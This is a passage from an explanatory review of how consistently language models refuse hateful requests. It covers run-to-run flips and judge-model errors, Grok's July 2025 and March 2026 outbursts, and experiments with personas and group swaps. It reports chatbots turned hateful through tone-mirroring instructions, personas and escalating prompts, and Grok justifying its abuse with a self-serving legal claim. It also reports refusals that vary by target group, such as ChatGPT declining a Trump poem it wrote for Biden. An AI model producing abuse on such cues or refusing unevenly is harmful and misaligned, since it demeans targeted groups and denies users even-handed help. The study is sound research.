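| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 22.8% | 26.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 18.4% | 27.7% |

Between 18 and 28 percent of requests flipped with their wording unchanged. Heverin's figures of 27.7 and 31.8 percent, from 25 runs with altered wording, are much less striking by comparison. We can't subtract one set of figures from the other because the models, requests and temperatures differ, but the results suggest that chance could explain a good share of what Heverin found.

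Larsen's flip rates depend heavily on how partial compliance is counted. The average across the four models was 24.9 percent with three labels, 17.8 percent when partial compliance counted as compliance, and 11.4 percent when it counted as refusal. Stability also varied so much by subject that the average is a poor guide to hateful writing. Requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable, with 89 percent scoring below 0.8 on the stability index, while no self-harm request scored that low. Requests containing obvious danger words such as "bomb" were slightly more stable than others, perhaps because models refuse more reliably when a request contains such words. But the correlation was only 0.18, and those requests may also be more clearly harmful.

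Some flips remain even at temperature 0, where the model should always pick the top token. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the result can vary slightly with the order of the additions, which can depend on which other requests the machine is processing. If two tokens are nearly tied, a rounding difference can swap them, and the rest of the answer then diverges. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) found that 1.0 to 4.3 percent of verdicts changed between runs with fixed prompts and no random sampling. In *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, Kadadekar (2026) reran 55 cases in which small models had seemed to change their answers when the batch of requests changed. Twenty-two flipped under ordinary software, and none did when the software fixed the order of calculation.

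Newer models also vary from run to run. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), which tests models that operate software tools, found that repeated runs exposed more failures in every model tested, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.6. Extra runs can't lower this count, but they raise it only if a model behaves differently from one run to the next.

In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) treats each answer as an independent trial with an unknown probability of failure. On that assumption, a model that refuses three times in a row could still comply up to 63 percent of the time, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. After 25 refusals in a row, that upper limit falls to about 11 percent. Larsen found that a single answer from Llama 3.1 8B matched the majority of 20 answers for 92.5 percent of requests, and ten answers matched it for 97.8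 percent.

A tester therefore has to run both versions many times and compare how often the model complies to show that rewording B as C made a difference. Suppose the model complies with B once in 25 runs and with C five times in 25. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 19 percent of the time, according to Fisher's exact test. The model would have to comply with C seven times to bring this below 5 percent.

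An edit meant to isolate one factor, such as the group a request is about, has to have a larger effect than an irrelevant rewording of the same size. Comparing it with repeated runs isn't enough, because models react to any rewording. When Yang and colleagues changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, the model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 14.9 percent of the time. When they paraphrased a sentence instead, it changed its answer 14.1 percent of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable. In another of their medical tests, 14 of 24 effects exceeded the variation between repeated runs, but 12 of those 14 disappeared when they used paraphrases as the baseline. Larger paraphrases can also cause more flips. On one question, the flip rate rose from 6 to 14 percent as the share of changed tokens rose from 5 to 60 percent.

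These experiments concern medical answers, and an imperfect paraphrase can change the meaning, which would set the baseline too high. The reasoning still applies to refusals, but not to B and C, which test sensitivity to rewording itself, so the right comparison there is repeated runs of B.

### "Did not refuse" and "did harm"

Researchers also have to decide whether each answer counts as compliance. The simplest method is to search for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and treat every answer without one as compliance. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) collected 100 answers from a model to each of 50 harmful requests. Every request received at least one answer without a listed refusal phrase, but manual reading found actual compliance for only about 42 percent of the requests. Some of the other answers were incoherent text that contained words from the request. Phrase searches can also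 count compliance as refusal, as in OpenAI's example of a model that disowns extremist views and then writes the recruitment pamphlet anyway.

In *HarmMetric Eval*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) propose that an answer is harmful only if it is unsafe, relevant to the request and useful for its purpose. An answer that repeats the prompt, goes off topic or agrees to help but then provides nothing is neither a refusal nor harmful. The usefulness condition suits instructions better than poems, since even a clumsy poem can express contempt. Some studies, including *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), now score refusal and harmful compliance separately.

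Large studies mostly use a language model as the judge, and its overall accuracy can be misleading. In *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk*, Hu, Wei and Atluri (2026) had people label 1,250 prompts and the answers that GPT-4 and GPT-5.1 gave without filters or a system prompt. Of 329 hateful prompts, 24 (7.3 percent) got a hateful answer. They then had GPT-5 grade the answers for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. GPT-5 agreed with the human labels 93.4 percent of the time, but so few answers were harmful that a judge that labelled everything safe would have agreed about 97 percent of the time. Only 23 percent of the content GPT-5 labelled harmful was actually harmful by the human labels, and it missed about half of the harmful content that people had found.

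Other checks have also found that judge models mislabel answers. In *SARSteer* (2025), people and a judge model labelled the same 500 answers, and the judge called 43 safe answers unsafe and three unsafe answers safe. All 43 began with a clear refusal and then added something harmless, such as an explanation of the danger. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that four widely used judges averaged only slightly better than chance on answers that mostly came from deliberate attacks on models. Answers to plain requests like B and C may well be easier to judge.

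Judge errors can be mistaken for flips. When Kadadekar reviewed 63 apparent flips by hand, only 17 were real, and many of the rest were refusals in slightly different words. For 154 of Larsen's requests, Qwen 2.5 gave five identical answers in five runs at temperature 0, but the judge labelled those answers inconsistently for nine of the requests. A second judge, Llama 3.1 70B, agreed with the first, Claude 3.5 Haiku, on 89 percent of the answers they both labelled, most of which were refusals. But of the 2,915 answers that Haiku labelled as compliance, Llama labelled 940 as refusals. When Larsen kept only the answers on which both judges agreed, the flip rate fell from 26.8 to 17.5 percent.

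A judge can also be misled by surface wording, the same weakness the test is meant to find. Hu and colleagues attributed 47 percent of their judge's errors to educational or explanatory framing and 43 percent to particular trigger words. Such a judge could mark a good answer to D as harmful because it quotes the slogan, and pass a politely worded but contemptuous poem written for C. A model with surface-level refusal would then appear to handle C correctly, and only a person reading the poem would catch the mistake.

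## Instructions that change tone or role: the Grok incidents and persona experiments

Some of the best-known cases of chatbots writing hateful text began with an instruction about style. On the social network X, users can tag the chatbot Grok in a public thread, and its reply is also public. Grok's abusive posts made international news in July 2025, after its developer, then called xAI, changed its standing instructions, and again in March 2026, after users changed their requests.

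### July 2025: a change by the developer

On 4 July 2025, Elon Musk, who controlled both X and xAI, wrote that Grok had improved "significantly". By Tuesday 8 July it was praising Adolf Hitler, as NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reported. In one thread, Grok remarked on a Jewish-sounding surname, then produced antisemitic stereotypes when users asked what it meant. In another, a user asked which historical figure could best deal with Jewish people, and Grok named Hitler. Neo-Nazi accounts goaded it into recommending a second Holocaust, and other users got it to write violent rape stories. It seemed to stop posting text that Tuesday afternoon.

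xAI apologised late on the following Friday. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) printed much of the company's explanation. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, an update brought back a set of discarded instructions on how Grok should interpret users' posts. It stayed live for 16 hours, until about 3 p.m. on Tuesday, which fits NPR's timing.

To find the responsible text, xAI ran ablations, tests that remove parts of a system to see which ones matter. It named three "operative lines", which Willison (2025) reproduced. One told Grok to be blunt and not to fear offending people "who are politically correct". Another told it to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its reply. The third told it to write an engaging, humanlike reply without repeating information already in the original post.

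None of these lines mentions Jews, Hitler or any ethnic or religious group, and two of them would be ordinary in a style guide for a shop's social media account. According to xAI, the lines caused harm in combination with what users had written. When a user tags Grok, the earlier posts in the thread become part of the prompt. xAI said the line about tone led the model to prioritize matching those posts over "refusing to respond to unsavory requests", so it reinforced any hate speech already in the thread. Musk wrote on 9 July that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts".

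Engadget also reported that Grok sometimes made Nazi references without being asked, so people trying to make it misbehave can't explain the whole episode. The report is still consistent with xAI's account, because a hostile thread could have set the tone even when the user's own question was neutral.

### Which line was responsible?

NPR published its report before xAI gave its explanation, and blamed a different line. On Sunday 6 July, xAI had added a line to the published system prompt telling Grok not to "shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided they were well substantiated. xAI removed the line on Tuesday.

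The order of events somewhat supports xAI's account. The published line had been in force since Sunday, while the discarded instructions returned late on Monday, shortly before the worst posts. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* found a very similar line in the revised prompt, now with a demand for "empirical evidence, rather than anecdotal claims". When Grok went back to posting and users called for "MechaHitler" to return, it described the episode as a bug. So the published line was probably not enough to cause the behaviour by itself. But the revised prompt also told Grok not to engage directly with users who seemed to be provoking or manipulating it, so its later behaviour doesn't isolate the effect of that line.

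The published line could still have been part of the cause. If Grok turned hateful only when its prompt contained both an instruction to match the thread's tone and an invitation to be politically incorrect, removing either one would have stopped it. Ablations on the discarded instructions would then correctly identify the line about tone as a cause, but they wouldn't rule out the published line. In its explanation, xAI didn't say whether it also tried removing the published line. The company took Grok offline and deleted that line on the same day, so outsiders never saw the effect of either change alone.

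xAI also gave no counts. Its explanation leaves out how many threads and runs it tested, and how many hateful replies remained after it removed each line. The company also had an interest in the answer, since a stray piece of old code is less embarrassing than an instruction it had chosen to publish. The Decoder was sceptical for a related reason, arguing that the episode grew out of Musk's efforts to build a political stance into the model.

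In an earlier incident, in May 2025, Grok repeatedly raised false claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa, and xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt. The company then began publishing the prompt but never released the altered version, so researchers couldn't test it.

If xAI is right about July, Grok's refusals were superficial in an important respect, because an update to its instructions about tone made it more likely to praise Hitler in response to the same request. OpenAI's rules, by comparison, don't let any system prompt unlock hateful content.

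On the Tuesday night, the Grok account posted that xAI had "taken action to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X". This suggests that the software around the model had either not been filtering Grok's posts or had been filtering them too weakly.

### March 2026: a change by users

In early March 2026, X users began asking Grok for "vulgar" comments and telling it not to hold back. Rob Harris of the British broadcaster Sky News reported in *Grok posts about fatal football disasters 'sickening', says government* (2026) that Grok responded with profane and racist abuse of Islam and Hinduism. It also falsely blamed Liverpool supporters for the 1989 Hillsborough disaster, in which 97 fans died, and blamed the Glasgow club Rangers for a fatal disaster at its stadium in 1971. Inside World Football's *Grok’s offensive Man Utd and Liverpool posts condemned* also lists the Heysel stadium disaster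 and the death of the Liverpool forward Diogo Jota among the subjects of the posts.

Asking for a vulgar comment on a religion is different from asking for a comment on it, so these requests weren't rewordings of harmless ones. Users had moved from something like request A towards something like request B, and a model should decline B. The reports don't show whether Grok would have declined the same abuse in milder words.

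The football posts are a harder case, because Grok seems to have added the worst part itself. TechRadar's *Elon Musk’s Grok sparks outrage with vulgar posts* described a request for a vulgar attack on Manchester United. Grok responded with a reference to the 1958 Munich air disaster, which killed 23 people, including several of the club's players. A model could reasonably accept that request and write something rude about the team's defending without mentioning anyone's death. Refusing based on the meaning of the request wouldn't have been enough here, because the model also had to check what it was about to write.

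When a user objected to the abuse of Liverpool fans, Grok replied that it didn't count as hate speech under British law, since football supporters aren't a protected group. OpenAI's definition of hate is similarly limited to protected groups. But British prosecutors have been bringing cases against fans who mock the Hillsborough dead, so the posts weren't clearly legal.

Harris noticed that Grok had stopped responding to some requests for "vulgar" comments, and suggested that it might now be programmed to ignore certain terms. If so, the filter would miss requests for the same abuse that used a synonym, and it could block a harmless question about Vulgar Latin.

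### What X and the regulator did

X deleted the posts that Sky News had flagged, but Inside World Football found others still visible on 9 March. Reuters' *X probes offensive posts by xAI's Grok chatbot, Sky News reports* (2026) relayed Sky's report that X's safety teams were urgently investigating. At a Foreign Affairs Committee hearing on 9 March, X executive Wifredo Fernández told members of Parliament that the company had acted against the posts and its engineers were looking into the cause (*Oral evidence*, 2026).

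On 24 April, in the company's next letter to Parliament, *Follow-ups from March Committee hearing*, Fernández (2026) answered a question about Grok and violence against women by listing xAI's safeguards: training to decline harmful requests, a basic refusal policy in the system prompt, and filters on inputs and outputs for certain kinds of risk. The letter didn't include what the engineers had found. If all of these safeguards were already running in March, they didn't stop the posts.

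Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, knew about the posts. It can fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide revenue. In a written answer of 20 April, a minister left any decision on enforcement to Ofcom alone (Parallel Parliament, *Grok*, 2026). Ofcom had opened an investigation into X under the Online Safety Act on 12 January, about two months before the vulgar posts, because of sexualised images that Grok had made of real people. The case was still open on 14 October (Ofcom, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026). That day Ofcom narrowed it to X's duties on illegal content and on complaints and reporting, according to Digital Policy Alert.

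Ofcom has mostly treated hate speech on X as a matter of what users post. In May, Ofcom (2026) announced commitments from X on how it reviews reports of illegal hate and terrorist content. *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (The News International, 2026) reported that Ofcom still had serious concerns in October, although X had become faster. Neither the commitments nor the concerns were specific to Grok's posts in March. The football posts might also fall outside a hate speech case, for the reason Grok gave.

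### How often Grok posts toxic replies

News reports collect the worst examples, so they can't show how common such replies are. For *@GROKSET*, Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026) gathered 182,707 threads involving Grok, containing 1,098,394 posts, from March to early October 2025. They ran Grok's replies through Detoxify, a classifier that scores text for several kinds of toxicity. It flagged 366 of the replies, or 0.09 percent. It labelled 150 of these obscene, 117 generally toxic, 63 insulting and 36 sexually explicit. It flagged none as a threat or as an "identity attack", the category closest to hate speech.

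Three people then read all 366 replies to see what had led up to them, and rarely found unprovoked toxicity. In one common pattern, a user asked Grok to play a character. In the other, which the researchers call tone mirroring, a user swore at Grok or used aggressive slang, and Grok replied in the same style.

Most of this is far from a racist tirade. In the researchers' example of a persona, a user asked Grok to translate a message of condolence about floods in Nepal into the voice of a rapper, with added swearing. In their example of mirroring, a user asked why a dead animal's feet moved in boiling water, then insulted Grok, which gave a correct explanation full of profanity. Migliarini and colleagues count such replies as failures of shallow safety training, but the first could equally be seen as Grok following a request for swearing. The examples are good evidence that Grok adopts the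 tone a user requests or uses, but much weaker evidence that it stops refusing harmful requests.

The absence of identity attacks is odd in a collection that covers July 2025. X removed many of the worst posts, which probably explains part of the absence and is why the researchers call their rate a lower bound. Sampling may explain more, because in July they collected only about 150 conversations for every six hours, so the 16 hours of the faulty update would have contributed about 400 threads. Detoxify may also miss insinuation that contains no slur or threat, such as a knowing remark about a surname.

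We also can't tell from the data how much a persona raises the risk, because the researchers started with toxic replies and then looked at the requests that led to them. To estimate the effect, they would also have to count the persona requests that got a non-toxic reply, and there may have been thousands.

### Detecting a changed system prompt

Outsiders noticed the July update because the posts were so extreme. *Don't Change My View* (Kröger and Barkett, 2025) tested a way to detect less obvious changes without access to the model or its instructions. An auditor asks a chatbot the same general questions on two occasions, repeating each question several times. A second program turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The auditor averages the embeddings from each occasion to get μ₁ and μ₂, then computes their cosine similarity,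 *s* = (μ₁ · μ₂) / (|μ₁||μ₂|), which is 1 when the two averages point in the same direction.

Some difference will appear by chance, so the auditor needs a baseline. For each question, a program pools the answers from both occasions, shuffles them into two new groups and recomputes *s*. It repeats this many times. If fewer than 5 percent of the shuffles produce a similarity as low as the original, the auditor concludes that something has changed.

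Kröger and Barkett tried a test for detecting changed system prompts on Grok 4, using its published prompt and a version they had edited to favour a conservative Christian worldview. The test classified all 50 comparisons correctly, 37 with a changed prompt and 13 without. With shorter invented prompts, it was right 95 to 100 percent of the time for GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Claude Sonnet 4. Some of those prompts cast the model as a believer in a conspiracy theory and told it not to mention the belief. The test detected the change from answers to general political questions.

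A change to the system prompt can shift a model's answers in a statistically detectable way, even on questions the change doesn't mention. But the Grok 4 result comes from repeated tests of one edited prompt, not from 37 different edits. With no false alarms in 13 tries, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 21 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. At the 5 percent threshold, an auditor who checked daily should expect a false alarm about every 20 days.

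A bigger limitation is that the test responds to any change. Earlier work on the same method found that typing errors in a system prompt could trigger it. The test would probably have raised an alarm on 8 July 2025, but it might also have raised one if xAI had only corrected some punctuation. It doesn't measure hate, so somebody would still have to read the answers.

### Earlier experiments on personas and framing

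Researchers had seen a few words change how a model writes about a group well before Grok existed. In *Persistent Anti-Muslim Bias in Large Language Models*, Abid, Farooqi and Zou (2021) studied GPT-3, an OpenAI model that at the time only continued text. They gave it the opening of a joke in which two Muslims walk into a place, and 66 of 100 continuations involved violence. Violence was much less common when the opening was about another religious group. When they added a short sentence before the opening that described Muslims with a strongly positive adjective, the violent share fell to 20 percent for the six adjectives they highlighted. That was still higher than the rate for other religious groups.

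Unexpectedly, the adjective "calm", which is roughly the opposite of violent, made no significant difference. "Hard-working" and "luxurious" worked better, apparently because they moved the story to another topic. GPT-3 was not refusing anything in this experiment, so the results concern what a model writes by default. But they show the same sensitivity to framing in a model that was not trained to be a polite assistant.

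Deshpande, Murahari and colleagues (2023), in *Toxicity in ChatGPT*, tested a model that did have such training. They used the system prompt to assign ChatGPT a persona, such as the boxer Muhammad Ali, and generated more than half a million answers. An automatic scorer rated the answers for toxicity. Toxicity rose as much as sixfold, depending on the persona. The model also wrote much more abuse about some targets than others, whichever persona it had.

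This is close to a controlled comparison, because the model and the questions stayed the same while the persona changed. But a persona changes what the user is asking for as well as how the answer should sound. A user who asks for a dictator's opinion of a minority is asking for a hostile one. A hostile answer could be a failure to refuse hateful content or a fair imitation of the kind a history teacher might want, and both could get the same toxicity score.

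In *Down the Toxicity Rabbit Hole* (2024), Dutta, Khorramrouz and colleagues used repetition instead of a persona. They started with a statement that the members of some group were nice, or were not nice. They asked Google's PaLM 2 for a more toxic version, fed the result back in, and asked again. They did this for 1,266 identity groups and then tried several other models. The process produced racist, antisemitic, misogynistic and other toxic text.

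The user openly asks for toxic text at every step, so this method doesn't trick the model with a small change. A model that refused requests based on their meaning should decline the first one. The model's last answer becomes part of the next prompt, so each escalation makes the next one look like a modest addition. The faulty Grok update produced a similar loop, in which hate speech already in a thread made Grok more likely to add to it.

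Developers have replaced all of these models, so the effect sizes probably don't apply to current ones, but the pattern has persisted. Migliarini and colleagues cite Deshpande's work when they describe users bypassing Grok's filters by assigning it a character. The March 2026 posts show that asking for a rude style could still produce abuse of religious groups three years later.

### A mixture of writers

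One explanation for these results is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of writer, because its training text comes from encyclopedia editors, football fans, extremists and others. The next word depends on who is writing, so a model that predicts well has to pick up clues about the writer from the text so far. On this view, a prompt makes the model more likely to imitate some kinds of writer and less likely to imitate others, rather than switching a hateful mode on or off.

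We can write this as a mixture. If *P*ᵢ is the way writer type *i* continues a text, and *w*ᵢ is the weight that the prompt gives to that type, then

*P*(next word | prompt) = Σᵢ *w*ᵢ *P*ᵢ(next word | prompt).

The weights follow Bayes' rule, which is easiest to use with odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

The prior odds are the odds that the writer is hateful before a cue appears. The likelihood ratio is how common that cue is in hateful writing divided by how common it is in other writing. Suppose the prior odds are 1 to 999, and each cue is ten times as common in hateful writing.

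| Cues in the prompt | Odds of a hateful writer | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 999 | 0.1% |
| One | 10 to 999 | 1.0% |
| Two | 100 to 999 | 9.1% |
| Three | 1,000 to 999 | 50.0% |
| Four | 10,000 to 999 | 90.9% |

All four cues are equally strong, but the first adds about one percentage point and the third adds about 41, because the first two have already brought the model close to the tipping point. Someone who sees only the third cue's effect will think that cue is unusually powerful. The same process could explain how three bland lines of style advice helped to produce Nazi posts. An extremist thread provides strong cues, and an instruction to match its tone adds to them. In a thread about gardening, there would be no hateful cues for the instruction to add to.

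The multiplication is valid only if the cues are independent given the type of writer, and real cues overlap. People who ask for something "vulgar" often also tell the model not to hold back, so the second phrase adds little evidence to the first. The starting odds are also invented. The equation describes how the output behaves and doesn't imply that the model contains a literal list of writers.

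The GPT-3 results fit this account fairly well. A sentence calling Muslims hard-working changed what GPT-3 wrote next, even though the sentence isn't an instruction and GPT-3 wasn't trained to follow instructions. "Calm" might have failed because people often write about calm in connection with violence, which would make it a poor clue that the text is about something other than violence. That explanation comes after the fact, and Abid and colleagues didn't test it.

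Another explanation for trained assistants is that the model simply follows instructions. xAI blamed lines that told Grok to reflect the tone of a post, which it did. Migliarini and colleagues likewise think that Grok gives an instruction to play a character priority over its refusal training. The two explanations predict different replies to a hostile thread when the prompt contains no instruction about tone. The replies should still get nastier if the model is responding to cues, though perhaps not by much, but they should stay polite if it is following instructions. The tone mirroring in GrokSet is some evidence for cues, since those users hadn't asked Grok to swear at them. But Grok had a system prompt throughout, and other lines in it may have encouraged mirroring.

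NPR quoted Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, as saying that language models don't "precisely understand their system prompts" and are still predicting the next word. This is true of how the program runs, but a program that is good enough at predicting what an obedient assistant would write also follows instructions.

### A theorem about misaligning prompts

Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, turned the mixture idea into a theorem. They score text for some behaviour on a scale from −1, as bad as possible, to 1. They then write the model as a mixture of a badly behaved part and the rest:

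*P* = α*P*₋ + (1 − α)*P*₊.

The number α is the weight of the bad part before any prompt. The theorem needs three assumptions:

- α is greater than zero, however small.
- Text from the bad part is recognisable. On average, each new sentence drawn from *P*₋ is more probable under *P*₋ than under *P*₊, by at least β on a logarithmic scale.
- The bad part stays bad. Whatever text comes first, its continuations have an average score no higher than some negative number γ.

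Under these conditions, for any small margin ε, there is a prompt after which the whole model's average score is at most γ + ε. The number of sentences the prompt needs grows roughly as (ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε)) / β.

The proof extends the table above to more rows. The prompt is made of sentences taken from the bad part, *P*₋, and each one multiplies the odds in favour of *P*₋ by about *e*^β. After *n* sentences the odds are about α/(1 − α) × *e*^(*n*β). With enough sentences the bad part dominates, and the model writes as that part would. If α is one in a thousand and β is 2.3 (about the natural logarithm of 10), three sentences bring the odds to about even.

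Discouragingly for developers, the length of the harmful prompt grows only logarithmically as α shrinks. If training cut α from one in a thousand to one in a trillion, a billionfold improvement, the prompt would need only nine more sentences to reach even odds. Wolf and colleagues also show that a protective system prompt makes the harmful prompt longer but doesn't rule it out. They suggest that preference training could backfire by making the good and bad parts easier to tell apart, which raises β.

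A high β should make it easy to prompt a model out of a mode as well as into it, because the mode is easy to recognise. There is a hint of this in the experiments by Li and colleagues, where an instruction to be respectful reduced toxicity more in the model trained on 4chan posts than in the one trained on clean text.

How far the theorem applies to real chatbots depends mostly on its third assumption, that part of the model keeps writing hatefully whatever text comes before. Any model that samples from its whole vocabulary gives some probability to every possible text, including every hateful one, but it might produce a hateful sentence occasionally without having such a stable part. Personas make the assumption more plausible because they show that models can hold a character for many sentences, but they don't prove it.

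The theorem also treats the prompt as evidence about whoever is writing the answer. This suits a model like GPT-3, because the prompt and the continuation look like one document by one author. A chat model's input has markers that separate the user's words from the model's own, so the model can learn that an abusive user is no reason for the assistant to be abusive. In the mixture's terms, hateful text from a user would then have a likelihood ratio near 1. Grok's tone mirroring suggests that its training hadn't fully achieved this, and the discarded instructions explicitly called for mirroring.

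The harmful prompt in the proof consists of sentences from the bad part, so a user who wants hateful writing has to supply some first. An input filter, which the theorem doesn't cover, could catch this. The theorem guarantees that a suitable prompt exists, but not that it is short, easy to find or innocent-looking. The users who got abuse out of Grok in March 2026 used a much simpler prompt than the one in the proof, asking it to be vulgar.

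## The same request about a different group

The name of the target group is one of the easiest parts of a prompt to change while keeping the rest the same. A tester writes a request with a blank for the group, fills it with different names and compares how often the model refuses. Request B, the poem of contempt for a religious group, could name Sikhs, Christians or Taoists. The poem would demean whichever group it named, so a model that refuses because of what the user wants should refuse equally often for each.

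The test works only when the same rule protects both groups. OpenAI's two roommate ads, for example, call for different answers because its rule protects race but not parenthood. Swapping the group can also change how a sentence reads. "That woman" is an everyday way to refer to one person, while "that trans person" draws attention to the group.

### Forty-one groups

Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, ran this test on GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They tested Gemini twice, once with its safety filter off and once with the filter blocking only content it rated high-risk. They turned 800 harmful requests from an existing dataset into templates, such as one for an essay on why a group shouldn't hold important jobs. They filled each template with each of 41 groups, which gave 32,800 prompts.

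A keyword search picked out most of the refusals, and each model then classified its own remaining answers as refusal, partial refusal (complying but adding a disclaimer) or compliance. When checked against human labels on 500 answers, 86 percent of which were refusals, this method was very accurate for refusals but poor at separating partial refusal from compliance. The refusal rates are therefore more reliable than the compliance rates.

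All the models refused most often when the target was Jews or Muslims, and least often when it was Taoists. Refusal rates were also low for atheists and Christians. Among nationalities, Mexicans had one of the three highest refusal rates in every model, while Americans, Canadians and the French had some of the lowest. Requests about transgender men and women were generally refused more often than requests about men or women. Among sexual orientations, models complied most often when the target was heterosexual people, but the orientation with the highest refusal rate varied by model.

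Khorramrouz and Levy used chi-square tests to check whether the mix of answers differed between groups by more than chance. It did in 15 of 16 tests (all with p below 0.001), the exception being gender in GPT-4o. Large samples can make trivial differences statistically significant, so the table also gives Cramér's V in brackets, calculated from each chi-square value assuming 800 answers per group.

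| Trait | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B | Gemini 1.5 Pro, filter off | Gemini 1.5 Pro, filter on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 10.9 (0.04) | 867.5 (0.33) | 293.3 (0.19) | 621.7 (0.28) |
| Nationality | 944.2 (0.17) | 1,702.4 (0.23) | 839.3 (0.16) | 1,615.3 (0.22) |
| Religion | 615.8 (0.19) | 1,269.3 (0.27) | 316.7 (0.13) | 700.8 (0.20) |
| Sexual orientation | 120.2 (0.12) | 369.6 (0.21) | 80.9 (0.10) | 206.8 (0.16) |

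Most of these associations are modest, and Llama's are the largest. Gemini's were stronger with the filter on for all four traits, so the filter may treat groups unequally, although it barely changed the overall mix of answers. Each prompt ran only once, so a different answer for two names on a single template could easily be chance. But chance should affect every group alike, and it largely averages out over 800 templates.

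The researchers also combined identities into 24 pairs, such as Mexican men, and tested each pair on 400 of the templates. When both identities had high refusal rates, the pair's rate usually fell between the two. Adding a transgender identity to a religion or nationality often raised the refusal rate. Adding "men" or "women" to a religion or nationality with a high refusal rate usually lowered it, except for Mexican women. The lower rate is hard to defend, because a request that demeans Mexican men still demeans people for being Mexican.

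### Jokes in both directions

*Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor* (Kim, Son and colleagues, 2026) uses requests that name both the person telling a joke and its target. The researchers filled 80 templates with pairs drawn from 33 identities, then swapped the two roles. The table gives the difference in refusal rates between the two versions, in percentage points. In every row, models refused more often when the first group was joking about the second.

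| Joker and target | Claude 3.5 Haiku | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-Reasoner | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wealthy, poor | 67.5 | 58.8 | 61.3 | 27.5 | 3.8 |
| Able-bodied, physically disabled | 50.0 | 47.5 | 63.8 | 48.8 | 10.0 |
| White, Black | 16.3 | 43.8 | 43.8 | 33.8 | 25.0 |
| Software engineer, janitor | 33.8 | 27.5 | 26.3 | 35.0 | 2.5 |
| Atheist, Jewish | 31.3 | 15.0 | 25.0 | 8.8 | 3.8 |

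These pairs had the widest gaps in their categories, so they overstate the typical difference. Reversing the roles also changes both the joker and the target, so a gap could come from either. Kim and colleagues found some evidence that the joker matters. Saying that the joker was blind or a janitor lowered the refusal rate by about 15 percentage points compared with requests that named only a target.

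Group differences also appear in image editing. *Physiognomy Revisited* (2026) reports more refusals when an editing request used the word "gay" than when it used "straight", and more for Asian and Hispanic identities than for Black or White ones.

### Four Chinese models

*Evaluating Chinese Large Language Models* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026; first posted in June 2025) tested Qwen-Turbo, Ernie 4.5 Turbo, DeepSeek-V3 and Hunyuan-Standard in Chinese. Its prompts combined 240 social groups with 87 personas and six versions of a one-line request, which asked for something generic, good, bad, negative, harmful or toxic about the group. The models wrote more than 1.4 million answers.

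The models refused the hostile versions more often, as they should. But they also refused more often when the target group was defined by sexual orientation, disease, disability, race, ethnicity or religion than when it was defined by age, education or socioeconomic status. When asked for something toxic, Qwen and Hunyuan refused more than 40 percent of the time for several of the sensitive categories. These rates are averages over many groups, so they could hide differences between groups in the same category.

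Personas had no uniform effect on refusals. Most lowered the refusal rate in Qwen and Ernie, while several raised it in DeepSeek. Wherever male and female personas differed significantly, the model refused more often as a female character. (Personas also made the answers more toxic.)

Liu and colleagues then sent identical prompts ten times. The refusal rate fell from about 30 percent to below 20 percent in Qwen, from 20 percent to about 8 percent in Ernie, and from nearly 50 percent to just over 30 percent in Hunyuan. DeepSeek's rate started at about 7 percent and was close to its minimum after a few repeats. The researchers describe this as refusal weakening under repetition, which seems to imply that the repetition itself caused the drop.

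That can't be the explanation, because each repeat was a separate request and the model had no memory of the earlier ones. Its chance of refusing should have been the same on the tenth attempt as on the first. The scoring is a more likely cause. In their main analysis, the researchers counted a prompt as refused only if the model refused it every time. If they applied the same rule here, the rate could only fall as they added repeats. Suppose a model always refuses 18 percent of prompts, refuses another 24 percent half the time, and answers the rest. It would refuse 30 percent on the first attempt, but only about 18 percent on all ten. If so, the result is more evidence of the random variation that Larsen measured.

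### Poems about politicians

The best-known dispute over a swapped name was about praise rather than contempt. On 31 January 2023, an editor at the news site AllSides asked ChatGPT for poems admiring Joe Biden, then the US president, and his predecessor, Donald Trump. ChatGPT wrote only the Biden poem, according to AllSides' *Biased AI?*. A tweet showing the same result drew 29 million views, and Elon Musk called the matter "a serious concern".

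Semafor's *ChatGPT’s creators can’t figure out why it won’t talk about Trump* reported that OpenAI had no rule or training aimed at Trump, and that its staff couldn't explain the refusal. Some critics suspected that the company had deliberately restricted the subject. Semafor suggested that raters had marked down inflammatory answers, and that the model had come to associate Trump's name with the vitriol around it online.

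ChatGPT's explanations were inconsistent. In Fox Business' *ChatGPT 'woke bias'*, it wrote that it had no political opinions and offered an objective poem about Trump instead. In The College Fix's *ChatGPT refuses to write poem admiring Trump, produces poem praising Biden*, it wrote that it could not admire or criticise any political figure, then praised Biden in five stanzas less than a minute later. That rule plainly didn't determine its answers. These reports can't show how often ChatGPT treated the two politicians differently, because a tester who got both poems had no story to publish.

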